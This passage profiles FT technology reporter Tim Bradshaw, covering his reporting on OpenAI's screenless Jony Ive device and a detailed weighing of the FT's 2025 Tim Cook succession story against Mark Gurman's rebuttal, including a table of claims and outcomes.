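In October 2025 Bradshaw, Cristina Criddle, Michael Acton and Ryan McMorrow reported that the AI device OpenAI was developing with Jony Ive, which would have no ordinary screen, had run into problems that might delay it. The FT described a gadget that would use cameras, microphones and speakers to take in its surroundings and would build a memory, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Jony Ive co-develop a secretive consumer AI device*. Heise online's *OpenAI and Jony Ive* said it would stand on a table.

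One problem was that the team had not settled how the assistant should sound or behave. They wanted it to be helpful without being intrusive or too eager to please. One source told the FT that the aim was "a friend who's a computer who isn't your weird AI girlfriend", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new AI device reportedly faces technical hurdles*. Getting this right is harder for a device that listens all the time than for a chatbot that answers typed questions, because the device has to judge when to speak and when to stop.

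The same constant listening made privacy hard to protect. The device would pick up conversations between people who had never agreed to use it, such as visitors, and OpenAI would have to decide what to record and keep.

Computing power was perhaps the most basic obstacle, and it connects the device to the Nvidia story. Every request to an AI model takes time on expensive chips, and a device that constantly monitors its surroundings may make far more requests than a person typing. BGR's *Report Casts Doubt On OpenAI And Jony Ive's Ambitious AI Device* quoted a person familiar with the matter, who said Amazon already had the computing power for its voice assistant, Alexa. OpenAI was still looking for enough to run its models on a mass-market device.

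None of this meant that the project was failing. Companies usually have unsolved problems a year or more before a product goes on sale, and people who describe them to a reporter may be frustrated or have lost an argument. A report of a possible delay is also hard to check later unless the company has published a release date.

Later reports fit the FT's description of the hardware. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's first product would be a smart speaker with a camera, due in early 2027, and that the company was also developing a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July Bloomberg reported that the speaker had no screen, ran on a battery and had parts that moved by themselves, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026).

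In an interview later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed only that the company was working on a "family of devices" that was "coming soon", and gave no date, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Not just one*. In August, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's latest details of the device's shape and price. If the 2027 date holds, the device will reach customers more than three years after the first reports of the talks, which is less than half the time Apple's headset took after Bradshaw reported on the team behind it.

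### What he has said about AI himself

Bradshaw contributes to the FT's podcasts and comment pages as well as its news pages, so he has had opportunities to give his own opinion of AI. He was a guest on a later Tech Tonic episode about Nvidia and the AI boom, presented by James Kynge. The FT's episode notes list him alongside Amir Salek, who helped create Google's AI chips, and Dylan Patel, lead analyst at the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. The episode covered the energy AI chips use, the competition to supply them and China's attempts to make its own. The notes end with separate thanks to Bradshaw, who may have helped prepare the episode, but they don't include what he argued.

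He does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of AI, such as whether advanced systems could escape human control or how strictly governments should regulate the companies that build them. His biography lists regulation among his subjects, and the 2025 story on China was about a government restricting purchases of AI chips, but reporting on a ban doesn't show whether he supports it. The sceptical article about Huang's party, which he wrote with two colleagues, doesn't show his view of these risks either. It criticised Huang's salesmanship and Britain's reliance on one supplier, which could worry someone whether or not they thought AI was dangerous.

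## The 2025 report on Tim Cook's succession and the dispute over it

On 14 November 2025, Bradshaw returned to Apple, which had been his main subject in California. He, Stephen Morris, Michael Acton and Daniel Thomas reported in the FT that the company was preparing for Tim Cook to step down as chief executive. Nine days later, Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, wrote that the story was false. Apple named Cook's successor in April 2026, but commentators still disagreed about whether the FT or Gurman had been right.

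### What the FT reported

The Irish Times ran the syndicated story as *Apple intensifies succession planning for CEO Tim Cook*. "Several people familiar with discussions" inside Apple told the reporters that its board and senior executives had recently intensified their preparations for Cook's succession. Cook might hand over "as soon as next year", meaning 2026. His most likely successor was John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, though Apple had made no final decision. Apple was unlikely to name anyone before it published its Christmas-quarter results in late January, and the timing of any announcement could still change.

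The sources also said Apple might act early in the year to give a new leadership team time to settle in before the developer conference in June and the iPhone launch in September. People close to Apple said the plan was unrelated to the company's current performance. Apple declined to comment.

The FT qualified nearly every claim, which made the story hard to disprove. "As soon as next year" would have been strictly accurate even if Cook had left in 2028. But the FT would still have looked wrong if Apple had chosen someone other than Ternus or made an announcement before Christmas, and few readers would have forgiven it if Cook had stayed for another five years.

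In a Pixel Envy blog post about the story, Nick Heer did not doubt it overall but called its timeline "real weird". The story's opening suggested Cook's retirement might be far off, but a few paragraphs later it seemed very close. Much of the later argument came from this ambiguity.

### Gurman's reply

Gurman had named Ternus before the FT did. In May 2024 he reported that people close to Cook expected Cook to stay for at least three more years, and that Ternus would then be the most likely successor. He also reported that Eddy Cue, the executive known as Cook's closest confidant, had privately told colleagues that Ternus should get the job. John Gruber quoted the article at length in Daring Fireball's *Time to Serve Some Delicious Claim Chowder Regarding the Cook-Ternus CEO Transition* and credited Gurman with being first. Gruber wrote that no significant reporting followed until the FT's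 story. That is a little unfair, because Gurman wrote in October 2025 that people close to Apple had "little doubt" Ternus would eventually be chief executive, according to MacRumors' *Gurman* (2025).

Gurman could fairly say in his newsletter of 23 November that the FT's claims about succession planning and Ternus were not news. He objected to the timing, summarising the FT as reporting that Cook was expected to step down between late January and June, and wrote that he would be "shocked" if that happened. He believed the story was "simply false". He also called it "premature" and had seen "few signs internally" that Cook was about to go, according to MacRumors' *Gurman*. In January 2026 he repeated that a change at the beginning of the year seemed unlikely.

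AppleInsider described the FT's story as a forecast that Apple would announce the succession in early 2026, and treated Gurman's newsletter as showing that no such announcement was coming. But Gurman had made a prediction about when Cook would leave.

Gruber also confused the two dates at first. In a headline in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025) for 1 December, he wrote that the FT had reported Cook would retire in the first half of 2026. He said of the FT and Gurman that "they can't both be right", but they could be if one was describing an announcement and the other a departure, because companies often name a new chief executive months before the old one leaves. In the same post, Gruber guessed that Cook would give up the job in the second half of 2026 and remain as chairman, which turned out to be a good guess.

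### The announcement and the handover

Apple (2026) announced on 20 April 2026 that Ternus would become chief executive on 1 September. Cook would keep the job through the summer, then become executive chairman and deal with policymakers around the world, among other duties. The board had appointed Ternus on 17 April, according to Apple's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing to the US financial regulator. The Next Web reported that Cook's last day as chief executive was 31 August. Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple unveils $2,000 iPhone Duo, its first foldable smartphone* that Ternus appeared with Apple's first folding phone at its Cupertino headquarters eight days after taking over.

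Apple therefore made the announcement in the first half of the year, and Cook left in the second. Set against those dates, the main claims did as follows:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FT: Cook might step down as soon as 2026 | Right: he did so at the end of August 2026 |
| FT: Ternus was the most likely successor | Right, though Gurman had reported it first |
| FT: Apple was unlikely to name anyone before late January | Right: it named Ternus on 20 April |
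| FT: an early announcement would let the new team settle in before June and September | Doubtful: Cook was still in charge in June, and Ternus started eight days before the iPhone launch |
| Gurman, May 2024: people close to Cook expected him to stay at least three more years | Wrong: he stayed about two years and four months |
| Gurman, November 2025: Cook was unlikely to leave by the middle of 2026 | Right |
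| Gurman, November 2025: the FT's story was "simply false" | Wrong |

Nobody outside Apple can check whether the board really had intensified its preparations by November, though the appointment five months later makes it plausible.

Gurman was right about when Cook would leave but misstated what the FT had written. The FT gave no date for the departure beyond "as soon as next year", and mentioned June only as the month of the developer conference. His mistake was easy to make, because a leadership team normally settles in after it has started work, so a reader could reasonably assume that the FT expected Ternus to be in charge by June. The FT could have prevented most of the argument by adding that the handover might come months after the announcement, but its sources may not have known that, or Apple may not yet have decided it.

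The timing was also the most valuable part of the story, because it gave investors who read the FT in November a better idea of the year than the common view, which was that Cook would stay longer. On the day of the announcement, the analyst Carolina Milanesi wrote in *In the Era of AI, Hardware Still Matters* (2026) that the industry had widely expected the change, "but not until 2027". She thought Apple had brought it forward.

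### Who was right

Gruber gave the FT the most generous verdict, writing that every word of its report had been "exactly correct". He calculated that 4 April was halfway between Apple's January results and its June conference, and noted that the announcement came 16 days later. This is good evidence that the FT's sources knew Apple's plans. But "exactly correct" is too strong, because late April only loosely fits "early in the year" and the reason the sources gave for an early announcement doesn't match what Apple did.

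Gruber also contradicted himself. He wrote that Gurman must be shocked, because Cook was stepping aside within the FT's time frame. A few sentences later he correctly pointed out that the FT had given a time frame only for the announcement. In that case Gurman had no reason to be shocked, since Cook was staying until the end of August, as Gurman had thought likely.

Gruber had criticized Gurman harshly before. In December 2025 Gurman reported that Johny Srouji, who ran Apple's chip work, had told Cook he was considering leaving. Srouji then told staff he had no plans to leave soon, and Gruber called the story a "colossal" blunder, in cruder words, in Daring Fireball's *Johny Srouji, in Memo Responding to Gurman Report* (2025). But Gruber doesn't automatically side with the FT, whose 2023 headset story he also criticized.

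Heer's judgement holds up best. In Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook Is Stepping Down as Apple CEO in September*, he credited Gurman with the scoop about Ternus and with being right that Cook would not leave by the middle of the year, and the FT with seeing that Cook's time was ending. He thought the FT was closer to the truth in spirit. Gurman had responded as though the FT had called the change imminent, but Heer noted that the story did not use that word. Heer also conceded that the phrase "as soon as next year" had given the newspaper a lot of leeway.

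Bospar (2026), a public relations agency, reached the opposite verdict on the day of the announcement. It named Gurman the clearest winner and gave the FT partial credit for the right person and year but the "wrong window". Its reasoning is inconsistent with the FT's text. Bospar first said the FT had claimed an announcement would come between January and June, which is roughly what happened. Further down the same page, it said the FT had reported a departure in those months, which the FT had not done.

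Bospar also accused Cook of denying something Apple had already decided. In March 2026, when an interviewer on Good Morning America asked about retirement, Cook answered, "I didn't say that. That's a rumor." The answer was evasive but not quite a denial, and the board did not appoint Ternus until a month later.

9to5Mac's *This detail about Apple’s CEO transition* (2026) was kinder to both outlets, suggesting that the FT could easily have been wrong and Bloomberg right. To 9to5Mac, the disagreement showed how well Apple could still keep a secret from reporters with excellent sources. That is partly true, since the board's decision stayed private from Friday until Monday. But the two accounts conflicted less than 9to5Mac suggested, because they were largely about different dates.

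Gurman does not appear to have withdrawn his "simply false" remark, or to have returned to the FT's story after Apple announced the handover. Bloomberg's *Apple’s CEO to Hand Reins to Deputy After Record-Setting Run* (2026) mentioned its own earlier reporting that Ternus was the heir apparent. In his newsletter of 26 April, which 9to5Mac summarised, Gurman said that Ternus had overseen the development of the folding phone. PhoneArena, drawing on the same newsletter, reported that Apple had timed the handover so that Ternus could present the phone. This is a more convincing reason for a September start than the one the FT's sources gave.

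The sources' motives are also unclear. In Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025) for 15 November, the day after the story, Gruber guessed that they might be board members speaking with Cook's blessing to make the eventual news less surprising. Heer noted that the story had appeared on a Friday after the stock market closed, a convenient time for Apple. Gurman rejected the idea that Apple or someone close to Cook had planted it. None of the three offered direct evidence. If Gruber guessed right, the FT's story was accurate partly because Apple wanted it published, and the reporters deserve more credit for being trusted with the news than for uncovering it.

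### Bradshaw's part in it

Gruber called Bradshaw "the FT's lead Apple reporter" and thought it no coincidence that his name came first. The description fits Bradshaw's years in California, but he has covered a broad range of technology from London since 2018, according to SXSW London's biography. The Wire China's *Patrick McGee* describes McGee, who shared the 2023 headset story with Bradshaw, as the FT's principal Apple reporter from 2019 to 2023. McGee then took two years' leave to write the book *Apple in China*, according to his website.

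The FT later hired Acton to cover Apple, Talking Biz News reported. He had spent the previous five years at MLex, a news service that covers regulation, and had worked in San Francisco since 2020. By October 2025 he was sharing FT bylines with Bradshaw, so the paper had an Apple reporter in California when the succession story appeared. His name came third in the story's byline.

Bradshaw may still have led the coverage that autumn. The byline lists him in San Francisco with Morris and Acton, and Thomas in London. Bradshaw could have been visiting, or the FT could have sent him back for a while, and his biographies may not have been updated. Without better evidence, it is safer to call him the FT's former lead Apple reporter, whose contacts at the company went back more than a decade.

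The order of the names gives Gruber's guess some support. It isn't alphabetical, since Acton would then come first, so someone at the FT probably chose to put Bradshaw first. A speaker in a podcast transcribed by Podcast Search also described the four bylines as "led by Tim Bradshaw". But the order doesn't show what each reporter did or whose sources the story used. The "several people" could all have been one reporter's contacts, or each of the four could have brought one, which would make the story stronger if those contacts had learned of the plan separately.

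Gruber wrote that Gurman owed an apology to the FT and to "Tim Bradshaw personally". If Gurman did owe an apology, he owed it equally to Morris, Acton and Thomas.
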